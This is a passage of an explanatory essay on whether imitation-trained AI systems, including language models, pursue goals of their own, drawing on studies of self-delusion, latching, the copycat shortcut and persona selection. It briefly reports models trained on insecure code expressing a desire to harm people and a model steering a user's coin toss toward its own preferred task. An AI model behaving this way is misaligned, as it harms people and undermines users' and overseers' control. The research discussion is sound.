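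An ordinary language model behaves as if there were one more factor, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, because its training did not distinguish its own words from other people's. The paper gives the example of an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The paper adds that if developers include a model's output in later training data, the new model will learn the old one's guesses as if informed people had written them.

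This theory covers what a model does after a wrong guess, not why it guessed wrongly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, and its analysis does not rely on next-word prediction. Both accounts could be true, since the cause of a wrong guess may differ from the reason the model builds on it.

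Researchers have good evidence that language models build on their mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always answered first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave $13 \times 745$ as its factors, but in a separate session it denied that 13 is a factor. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. These models are old, but the result shows that a model can defend a wrong answer with claims it would otherwise reject.

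Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from newer open models. In the smallest model of one family, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model about thirteen times larger, the ratio was 1.71, although it made fewer unsupported claims overall. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the models' word probabilities after a first fabrication, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 per cent. The adjustment may bring in some of the stronger model's knowledge, so this result does not quite isolate the effect of the first fabrication.

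Other experiments test how a model treats text that appears to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer 64.5 per cent less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it answer again. The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible.

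The theory is consistent with these results if the replies in the models' training data came from better-informed writers than the questions did, since the same sentence would then be stronger evidence in a reply than in a question. Tsui's simpler explanation is that the example replies developers commonly use for training contain almost no corrections, so a model learns not to correct its replies and need not infer anything about what the writer knew. When Tsui trained one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, the gap shrank by 76 per cent, which supports this explanation.

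*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, reports a result that looks more like self-delusion as Ortega and colleagues describe it. Researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning in a grid task and added a sentence that began "Looking at the grid again" and declared the agent's second choice to be the correct move. When the agent had given its intended move a probability below 0.7, its preference switched every time, and even at 0.95 or above it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. The agent's choice changed as if it had looked at the grid again, though it had not. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, the experiment shows how much a made-up observation can sway an agent's choice, but not how often a model invents one.

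False statements can mislead a model wherever they come from. *PHRBench* (2026) put them in questions given to 18 models, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Self-delusion cannot explain this drop, because the models did not generate the statements.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model's past errors can lead to more errors in a task with no hidden facts. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. When they planted wrong totals in a model's earlier replies, its accuracy at the hundredth turn fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models could see the list, so the errors could not have misled them about its contents. The errors may instead have been evidence about the writer, since someone who has made many mistakes will probably make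 more. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that reasoning afresh at each turn reduced the influence of earlier answers.

Douglas and colleagues produced self-delusion in small sequence models trained on simple games, where they controlled what the demonstrators knew. None of the language-model experiments above varied what the writers of the training text knew, so they do not show whether hidden context causes the snowballing. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on text that includes the facts its writers relied on and one on text that leaves them out. If Ortega and colleagues are right, the second copy should build on its own wrong guesses much more often.

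## Repetition that looks like determination

The deluded imitator that pulled one poor arm eighteen times in a row was *latching*, or repeating its own earlier action despite feedback that the action was wrong. Engineers had seen this problem by 2006 in driving systems trained by imitation. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) lists reports of such systems repeating their last steering, braking or accelerating action.

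Latching can look like stubborn pursuit of a goal because determined people also repeat actions that have not worked. But determined people respond more to feedback. Someone tugging at a stiff drawer keeps going because the next pull might open it, and stops on learning that it is locked. A latching imitator repeats an action because it has just taken that action, and feedback hardly affects it. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing from the number of attempts about what the imitator might be trying to achieve.

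### One arm for ever

Swamy and colleagues tested when an imitator latches. They used a bandit with five arms, only one of which is right. Each pull produces a plus sign if the arm is right and a minus sign if it is wrong, but a fixed share of the signs are false. The expert knows the right arm and pulls it, with occasional lapses. The researchers varied the lapse rate and the share of false signs, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination.

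They compared two imitators that calculated exact beliefs about which arm was right. Neither was a trained network. The off-policy imitator treated its own pulls as if an expert had made them, as an ideal learner would after training only on recordings. The on-policy imitator treated its own pulls as interventions.

The on-policy imitator matched the expert except where exactly half of the signs were false, which left the feedback with no information. The off-policy imitator matched the expert in some settings. In others it chose an arm at random and repeated it forever, even after thousands of steps of mostly negative feedback, so it ended up on the right arm one time in five. The change between these outcomes was abrupt, and a slightly less reliable sign or a slightly more careful expert could cause it. Swamy and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

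### Why the change is so sharp

As in the earlier bandit, a failed pull gives the off-policy imitator conflicting evidence: the pull itself counts in favour of the arm, and the minus sign counts against it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expert's lapse rate and $\delta$ the share of false signs. A failed pull then multiplies the odds that this arm is right, compared with any one other arm, by

$$\frac{4(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

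The 4 appears because the expert's lapses are spread over four wrong arms. If the expert lapses 10 per cent of the time, the first fraction is 36. When 1 per cent of signs are false, a minus sign is 99 times as likely on a wrong arm as on the right one, so a failure cuts the odds to about a third (36/99) and the imitator tries another arm. When 10 per cent of signs are false, a minus sign is only 9 times as likely on a wrong arm, so each failure makes the odds four times as high (36/9).

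For this expert, the boundary lies where about 97 per cent of the signs are true. Crossing it changes the effect of a single pull only slightly, but the effect compounds. Fifty failures that each multiply the odds by 0.9 reduce them to about half a per cent of their starting value, while fifty that each multiply them by 1.1 raise them more than a hundredfold. Just past the boundary, an imitator can still, by luck, try the right arm before its belief in a wrong one has built up. Where the signs are much less reliable, the first random pull almost entirely determines the outcome.

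The formula also implies that an expert who makes fewer mistakes can be harder to learn from. If the expert lapses only 1 per cent of the time, the first fraction rises to 396, and the signs must be true more than 99.7 per cent of the time for a failure to count against an arm. In the simulations, too, the off-policy imitator coped with a wider range of false signs when its expert made more mistakes.

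### What recovery requires

Swamy and colleagues prove that an on-policy imitator can eventually match the expert's average performance under two conditions. First, the history must eventually contain enough information about the hidden context for the imitator to judge its actions. Second, an expert who took over after any single mistake must be able to recover while losing at most a limited amount of reward, $H$. The long-run gap between the imitator's average reward and the expert's is then at most $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the imitator's remaining error on the situations it reaches itself. The bandit easily satisfies both conditions, since a wrong pull wastes only one turn and the next pull can be of any arm. The proof for the bandit also assumes that the imitator sometimes pulls an arm other than the one it intended, so that every arm keeps getting tested.

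The guarantee for off-policy imitators is much weaker, because it adds up all their errors, including early ones. For example, if a robot walking along a cliff steps over the edge at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, its error rate shrinks towards zero, but its chance of still being on the path after 1,000 steps is 1 in 1,001. Training on recordings would show steady improvement, because the recordings contain only an expert who stayed on the path.

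The researchers also trained neural networks to control a simulated running cheetah. The expert received the target speed as input, while the imitators received only a signal showing whether they were running above or below it. The last few observations and actions should have helped the imitators infer the target. Adding this history made the behavioural clone perform worse, but caused no sharp decline in an imitator trained with the on-policy method DAgger. This fits the bandit result, although repetition in a trained network may have causes other than self-delusion.

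### The copycat shortcut

An imitator can get stuck repeating an action even when it can see everything that guided the expert. Wen and colleagues give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts every action in the recording except the switch from brake to throttle. A clone that learns this rule, known as the *copycat shortcut*, gets a very low loss without using the traffic light. On the road, it keeps braking because it was already braking, and it never pulls away.

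Repetition that looks like determination is a common form of *causal confusion*, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. If the dashboard is masked, the clone has to learn when to brake from what it sees on the road.

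To test this, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action as a small number on the screens of Atari video games. In Pong, a clone given the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Information about the car's past positions improved the clone's predictions, but the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 and interventions from 1.30 to 2.94. The collision counts varied widely, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

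Wen and colleagues expect the shortcut when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can easily recover past actions from what it observes. They looked for it in six simulated robots by training a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. Every clone was more predictable than its expert. The network's error for the cloned cheetah was about a third of its error for the expert cheetah, and its error for the cloned humanoid was about one thirty-eighth of its error for the expert humanoid. The more predictable clones also tended to earn less reward.

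How the shortcut looks to an observer depends on what the imitator was doing. Some of the cloned cheetahs never started to run, which can look like apathy. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe a clone that keeps driving towards a pedestrian and brakes late or not at all, which can look like a reckless determination to get somewhere.

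The shortcut and self-delusion can produce identical behaviour, and Swamy and colleagues treat "copycat problem" as another name for latching, but the causes differ. The shortcut is a flaw in the predictor, because a clone that watched the traffic light would predict the driver better than a copycat does. Self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor. Telling the imitator which arm is right would cure self-delusion, but it would not help a clone that ignores a light already in view. Ortega and colleagues do not discuss the shortcut, but they call self-delusion unrelated to the problems caused by observational confounding, which seem to include the shortcut. Either cause could explain why the cheetah got worse with more history, since its target speed was hidden and its past actions were in view.

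### Measuring and removing the shortcut

The shortcut is hard to detect in recorded traffic, because a car's last second of movement usually does indicate where it is going. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tried to break that link in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They took 3,888 scenes of real driving and added destinations that the driver could have chosen but did not, for a total of 9,096 test cases. A planner trained by imitation reached the destination in 51 per cent of the original cases and 21 per cent of the enlarged set. It got stuck, meaning that it did not arrive, crash or leave the road, in 33 per cent of the original cases and 61 per cent of the enlarged set.

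Those figures overstate the problem. The planner predicted six paths and followed the most likely one regardless of the destination, so it had little chance of reaching an unusual destination. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose the predicted path that ended nearest the destination, the car arrived in 31 per cent of cases and got stuck in 45 per cent. This result is still poor, which suggests that the car's recent movement limited which paths the planner proposed. A version with added reinforcement learning, which received the destination as an input, arrived in 50 per cent of cases and got stuck in only 1 per cent. But it collided more often (22 per cent against 16) and left the road much more often (27 per cent against 9).

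Other researchers have tried to remove the shortcut using recordings alone. Wen and colleagues trained a network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. This raised a simulated walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296. The expert, which had fuller observations, averaged 2,428. Chuang and colleagues added a separate memory network to their driving clone and trained that network to predict the *change* in the expert's action. While the expert keeps braking, the change is zero, so copying the last action no longer helps.

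Swamy and colleagues doubt that such offline remedies can have strong theoretical guarantees, or that gains in simulation will necessarily carry over to the real world. They argue that only interaction with the environment reliably prevents early errors from compounding. Their objection is strongest when the expert knew something that the recordings omit. An offline method may still help considerably if the scene contains everything the expert used, as it seems to have done with the walking robot.

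### Language models and their failed attempts

Language models that act as agents often repeat themselves too. *TIDE* (2026), which evaluates how agents improve during a task, reports a loop rate of 32 per cent for a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in a simple game called Frozen Lake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), an agent built on a small language model solved 42 per cent of its tasks, and 31 per cent of its failed actions exactly copied an action that had already failed in the same attempt. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not reduce the copying, but blocking it from producing the failed text again cut the rate to 8 per cent.

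A record of a failed attempt could make a language model less likely to repeat the attempt, because the record shows that it failed. It could also make repetition more likely, because the model continues text in the style of what came before, which now includes the failed attempt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, a study of models that see each of their earlier attempts with its score.

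In one experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, wrote programs to solve short programming problems. When it could not see any earlier attempts, 16.3 per cent of its programs matched one of ten it had written before. When it could see those ten, without scores, the rate rose to 34.3 per cent. Matches with the worst of the ten rose from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent of all its programs, and matches with the best rose from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent. Adding the true scores reduced matches with the worst only to 2.5 per cent.

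The researchers also measured how much showing a program to the model raised that program's probability. For the worst program, the log-probability per token rose by 0.416. Adding scores, whether true or false, changed that increase by at most 0.058, or about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the program. The scores did have some effect, and it was in the right direction. But marking every earlier program as a failure lowered the overall rate of repetition only from 30.5 to about 27 per cent, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30. Replacing the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered it to about 12 per cent, below the rate with no record at all.

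The scores had just as little effect on success. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 60 programming problems, which gave 360 pairs of task and model. In 14 of these pairs, true scores led to better results than random scores, reversed scores and no earlier attempts. The number is low partly because the earlier attempts did not help at all in 213 pairs, so the scores had nothing to improve. The 14 pairs are about a tenth of the remaining 147.

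These were not large models. The three open ones had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, the other three were mid-range commercial systems, and the team tested nothing above 100 billion parameters. The repetition figures come from a single model. The results therefore don't show that the strongest models respond so weakly to failure, and several findings suggest that size and presentation matter:

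- *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that a model with 2 billion parameters grew more certain of whichever action appeared most often in its record, even when that action paid badly. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family largely escaped this, though it then settled too early on the best action it had tried.
- *TIDE* also found that larger models adapted better, although many advanced models still fell into loops.
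- *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that performance dropped when the researchers removed the scores, and that simply asking for a different answer each time worked significantly worse than supplying them.
- When Kwon and colleagues replaced numerical scores with words such as "failure" and "partial success" in a simulated science course, reversing the labels did more harm than reversing the numbers had, which suggests that the model understood the words better.

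The disagreement with *Reward Is Enough* may be partly about measurement. That paper compared the best answer found so far, including in creative writing, whereas Kwon and colleagues mostly compared average scores. A weak influence on each attempt could still help a model find one very good answer among many. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) also points out that the experiments in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* did not separate repeating an action because it is frequent from repeating it because it failed.

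Like the snowballing experiments, these studies do not establish that self-delusion is the cause. The results fit a simpler account in which a failed attempt serves as an example to imitate. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that after a failure, the context must change in some way other than the addition of the failed action. Deleting the failed step does not help, because it returns the model to the situation that produced the failure. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its agent fell into fewer loops when its observations were noisy, perhaps because the noise kept the context from repeating. The number of loops correlated negatively with success (−0.69).

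### When the means fail

An observer can tell latching from pursuit by whether the agent changes its methods after they fail. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of language-model agents, applied a version of this check to agents that had already repeated an ineffective action three or six times. Some clicked the same button again without mentioning the earlier clicks. Others tried something else, with or without noting that they had been repeating themselves.

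Comparing what a system does after failure with what it does after success helps identify latching. A single repetition is not enough, because trying again is sensible if each pull opens a drawer one time in four, and a slot machine that fails once may still be the best in the row. Variety alone does not indicate pursuit either, because an agent that acts at random also varies what it does. In the two bandit runs described earlier, the deluded imitator repeated its last pull after 13 of 14 failures and 4 of 5 successes. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions did so after 2 of 8 failures and 9 of 11 successes. Two short runs prove little, but they illustrate the pattern to look for, in which a system pursuing something keeps the means that work and changes those that fail.

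## Imitators that learn to experiment and adapt

An imitator can learn to keep methods that work and change those that fail if its demonstrators do so in the recordings. To accurately predict demonstrators who try something, see the result and act on it, the imitator must learn how each result affects their next choice. It may then solve problems that none of its demonstrators faced. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that behavioural cloning can teach this kind of adaptation.

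### Test every variable, then act

Lampinen and colleagues built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which changing one variable can change others. The links, their strengths and the amount of random noise differ between episodes. An action sets one variable to 4 or −4. The player first gets five actions, enough to test every variable once and watch how the others respond. The player then gets a cue indicating one variable and has to make its value as high as possible.

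The demonstrator was a program that tested all five variables in order, starting with a randomly chosen one and choosing 4 or −4 at random each time. It then took the action that would raise the cued variable most. The imitator, a neural network with a memory of the episode, learned only to predict these actions.

In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or through other variables. The two could still rise and fall together if a third variable influenced both. In the test episodes, the best way to raise E was to set D or a variable that acted on E through D. Nothing in the network's design made it treat D like the other variables, since each variable had its own input and actions. An imitator that had only learned which variables tend to raise E would not have set D.

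The network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules can also do well at this task, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four such rules. One rule repeats the test that left the cued variable highest. Another repeats the test that changed the cued variable most, but reverses the test's sign if the cued variable fell. The other two fit straight lines to the observed values and pick the variable with the steepest slope, but only one of them controls for the other variables.

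A made-up example shows how the first two rules can fail. In these systems, when the influences on a variable add up to a negative number, the variable equals only a fifth of that sum. Suppose C receives 1.5 times A plus 0.9 times B, without noise, and everything starts at 0. Setting A to −4 brings C to −1.2, and setting B to 4 brings it to 3.6. Both rules then choose B. A player who has worked out the links sets A to 4, which brings C to 6.

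The network's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched any of the four rules, including in the systems where D affected E. This rules out the obvious shortcuts, though the network could still have used a different one.

The network also depended on its own experiments. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the testing phase from training and use, or only let the network watch the variables change on their own, it did much worse. Training on less varied recordings also hurt its performance. The original training set allowed 1,277 different arrangements of links. With 428, the network handled the new link less well, and with 195 it handled it poorly. Similarly, Larchenko and colleagues' household robot attempted more recoveries after training on 100 tasks than on 50.

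In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the demonstrator tested only them. When given a set of five that had never appeared together in training, the network tested each once, ignored the others, and used the results to reach its goal. Because the cue showed which variables to test, the network was applying a routine to new material rather than inventing an experiment.

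The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. In each game, a hidden rule rewards choosing an object that is unique in colour, shape or texture. The player alters one object at a time to find out which feature counts, then chooses among three objects that are each unique in a different way. The prompt contained four example games that covered only two of the features, and the new game used the third. Chinchilla could handle the third feature only if the examples included step-by-step reasoning or explanations such as "The rewarding dimension must not be color". To help the model, the researchers also picked the best of ten candidate prompts using games with the two familiar features.

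### Why this expert does not delude its imitator

These results are consistent with the theory of self-delusion, even though the network learned entirely from recordings. Ortega and colleagues warned that expert demonstrations alone cannot, in general, teach an agent to imitate the expert once the agent is in use. Their expert knew the best slot machine before the first pull, whereas the expert in the five-variable systems started without such knowledge and the recordings showed how it found out.

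The difference shows up in the formula for belief. Let $\theta$ be the hidden links and $h_t$ everything on record before action $a_t$, including any cue. For a whole series of actions and results, the earlier formula for conditioning becomes

$$P(\theta \mid a_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, \theta)\, P(a_t \mid h_t, \theta).$$

Here the expert's tests follow a fixed routine with random choices, and its final action depends on the test results, which are already in $h_t$. So

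$$P(a_t \mid h_t, \theta) = P(a_t \mid h_t).$$

So the last factor cancels out, as it did when everyone pulled the drawer just because it was closed. The imitator can treat its own tests as if an expert had made them and still reach the right belief.

If the people at the stuck drawer had not known whether it was locked, they might have tugged it lightly and gone for the key only if it didn't move. An imitator that copied the tug would also find out whether the drawer was locked.

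Text on the internet contains both kinds of demonstration. Lampinen and colleagues point out that scientific articles and descriptions of debugging report what someone did, what happened and why. Other writers state only what they already knew. A language model could learn to experiment from the first kind of text, and learn from the second kind to build on its own guesses. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models with active training to develop more robust strategies than those that learn only from recordings.

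### Copying how another system learned

A demonstrator can also start unskilled and improve over thousands of attempts. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs from their first episodes until they had mastered a task. They then trained a sequence model to predict the next action from a stretch of this history covering several episodes. Because the demonstrator keeps improving, the best prediction is often a slightly better action than the ones before it. When the model is used, it predicts from a history of its own attempts and improves from episode to episode without any change to its weights.

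One task, Dark Room, uses a 9-by-9 grid. The player knows its own position but not the goal's, and can locate the goal only by the reward for reaching it. In a harder version, the grid is 17 by 17 and the reward comes once per episode, so most of the record is failure. The model still learned to search for the goal and then return to it. In another task, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions appeared in training, and the model came close to the best possible score when tested on mostly new combinations.

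Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of model only on demonstrators that had finished learning. In most settings, this model failed to explore. When the researchers gave it a record of half-trained play to start from, it improved slightly and then levelled off, whereas the model trained on whole learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The theory of self-delusion predicts problems here, because the finished demonstrators had the goal's location stored in their weights and the recordings left it out. But the recordings also contained no exploration to copy, which could explain the failure by itself.

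The copy can learn faster than the original. This is partly because the original programs pooled the experience of many copies running in parallel, while each recorded history followed only one of them. The researchers also got a faster learner by keeping only every tenth episode of a single program's history, so that each recorded step covered more progress. The original programs ended up performing slightly better, though each could do only one task.

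Later researchers have mostly accepted that the method works but criticised its requirements and limits. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) calls it a strong baseline. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), it may need the histories of thousands of training runs, and the ability to adapt can appear and then fade as training continues. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) identifies the need for long histories as the obstacle to harder tasks. Laskin and colleagues had also named this need as their main limitation.

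The criticism most relevant to imitation comes from *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), which finds that such models tend to reproduce the inefficient behaviour of the program they copied. The copy can be faster and still have this flaw, since a model that skips nine episodes in ten can still take the same detours. What the model learns also depends on its training histories. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) suggests that a model may learn to adapt to a changing task if those histories included such changes. Ordinary text probably contains few long records of scored attempts that steadily improve, which may be one reason the language models that Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested made so little use of their scores.

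Algorithm distillation has clearly failed in some tasks that also limit how much damage the player may do. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that it rarely reached the goal in a simulated driving task in earlier evaluations. They replaced the gradually improving demonstrator with one that searches for the hidden task until its first reward or penalty, then exploits what it has found. This makes the demonstrator more like the expert in the five-variable systems, which also finished its tests before pursuing its goal.

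### Whose goal a language model infers

The network in the five-variable systems received its goal as a cue, but a language model often has to infer a goal from the preceding text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes do this when predicting the next word, by forming a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. This representation then influences what the model writes.

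Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. One group of authors believed the statements in set A, another believed those in set B, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single, unnamed author. After a small network had learned to predict 10,000 of these articles, a simple linear readout of its internal state identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but when Andreas started it in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type articles 89 per cent of the time.

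The encyclopedia is about beliefs. Andreas's evidence about goals is weaker and comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues on questions that people often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20. The models' answers clearly depended on what the supposed author was trying to do, but the experiment changed only the prompt, so it didn't locate a representation of that aim inside the models.

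Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly as keeping many possible characters in play and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot can answer consistently without settling on an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. In their view, a character can appear to have goals, but the underlying model, before any further training, has none.

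In the game, the chatbot's own answers narrow down the object much as the deluded imitator's pulls narrowed down the best arm. This does no harm, because there is no fact about the object for the chatbot to get wrong. A character's goal can work the same way. Once the model has written a few lines as a determined detective, those lines are good evidence about which character it is continuing, and using them as evidence keeps the detective determined. Treating its own lines as evidence does harm only when a line concerns the real world, like the guess that Maxwell wrote the paper.

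Much of the recent evidence for this view comes from the effects of further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that such training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. A malicious character would do both, so the training may have made such a character more likely. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not misbehave more broadly, presumably because writing such code on request does not suggest malice.

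The same article describes a result that does not fit a pure predictor. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose its next task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water. Although the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the version without further training stayed near 50 per cent. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences, and they do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

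A model can also infer a character correctly and still not pursue the character's goals very hard. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six language models play the characters from there. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the original stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often, the characters kept their goals but avoided irreversible steps and waited. They still described themselves accurately in interviews during the story.

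The researchers then removed the character's description at 3,846 decision points. About three times in four, the model still made a choice that the character might have made. Where the two differed, the model was more often the cautious one. All six models were commercial or open models with further training, so their caution may come more from that training than from imitation. Asking a model to play a person may also change little. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that instructions to act as a human participant had minimal effects on how models chose goals, and that most models also differed from people in how long they stuck to a goal.

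### One procedure, many goals

These imitators do much better on William James's test than the robots that pressed against an obstacle. By experimenting, the network in the five-variable systems found a route to E that had never existed in its training. The demonstrator never used D to raise E, so the network can't have copied that particular action. The demonstrator's procedure of testing everything and then acting on the results can explain the network's success, because it works for any arrangement of links.

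The procedure also works for any goal, since the network's skill at experimenting isn't tied to a particular variable. If the cue named B instead of E after the same five tests, the network would look for the best way to raise B. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about language models when they call the ability to simulate characters a kind of "meta-agency", which can serve whatever goals and beliefs a character has.

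Flexible pursuit therefore shows that a system is good at pursuing goals, but not necessarily that any of those goals are its own. Romeo had both the ability to find another way and the wish to reach Juliet, so James could treat the ability as a sign of the wish. In these imitators, the ability comes from training and the end comes from a cue, a prompt or a character, and greater skill at getting around obstacles does not change where the end came from.

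One could object that people often take goals from others. A locksmith who opens a door for a customer does intend to open it, and would try another tool if the first one broke. A goal given in a prompt might likewise become the system's own while the system acts on it, depending on what ownership requires and which entity would be the owner. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, find it hard to choose between the model as it runs in one conversation and two candidates that they define partly by the character.

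We would learn more about the locksmith's own goals from the locksmith's days off than from any skill with locks. The coin toss is a small example of this kind of evidence. The user's message gave the model no reason to prefer heads, yet after the further training, and only then, the model favoured the outcome that suited the Assistant.

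## When a goal counts as the system's own

A locksmith who adopts a customer's goal of opening a door still intends to open it. Whether an imitator can also make a demonstrator's goal its own depends on what having a goal consists in. Accounts differ on whether the criterion is how the system learned, how well attributing a goal to it predicts its behavior, how it works internally, or whether it maintains itself. They give conflicting results for imitators because cloning can produce some of these features without the others.

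### Learning to use a signal

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought governs it, and he explained thought through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account as three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with some feature of its surroundings. The system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, and the correlation must be part of the reason it learns this.

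Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets while exploring and finds them tasty. Its visual system already enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state indicates red pellets. For Dretske, the state now amounts to a belief that red pellets are there, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but on Dretske's account it doesn't act, because an engineer made the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske used as an example, doesn't act either, because it changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer without having learned to.

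A clone meets these conditions easily. A network that learns from recordings of the stuck drawer develops an internal state that correlates with a closed drawer, and it learns to pull in that state because people pulled when the drawer was closed. Dretske's three conditions do not exclude a network that learned from data, though he might have rejected this conclusion, since he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

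Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it develops patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas and learns to answer "panda" when those patterns occur. It therefore meets the conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

### Butlin's argument from training

Butlin starts from the idea that agents can succeed or fail. A heart can pump badly and a person can fail to open a drawer, but nothing a glacier does counts as a mistake. According to a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, pumping is the heart's function, and the standard it can fail to meet, because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Butlin extends this account to learning, which preserves the network weights that have the right effects and changes the others.

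Something can persist because of an effect it has without that effect being its function. For example, a leaking gas hose can stay unrepaired because its fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback create functions.

Having a function is not enough for a goal either, since a heart is not an agent. For Butlin, a whole system has a goal only if its learning selected outputs for their *instrumental value*, meaning their worth as steps towards a later result. Reinforcement learning does this. Imagine that the drawer is locked and the key hangs on a hook across the room. A program receives a reward of 1 when the drawer opens and 0 at every other step. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the reward that will follow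 if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. In *Q-learning*, a common method, the program corrects this estimate after each action in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Here $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there. The factor $\gamma$, say 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less.

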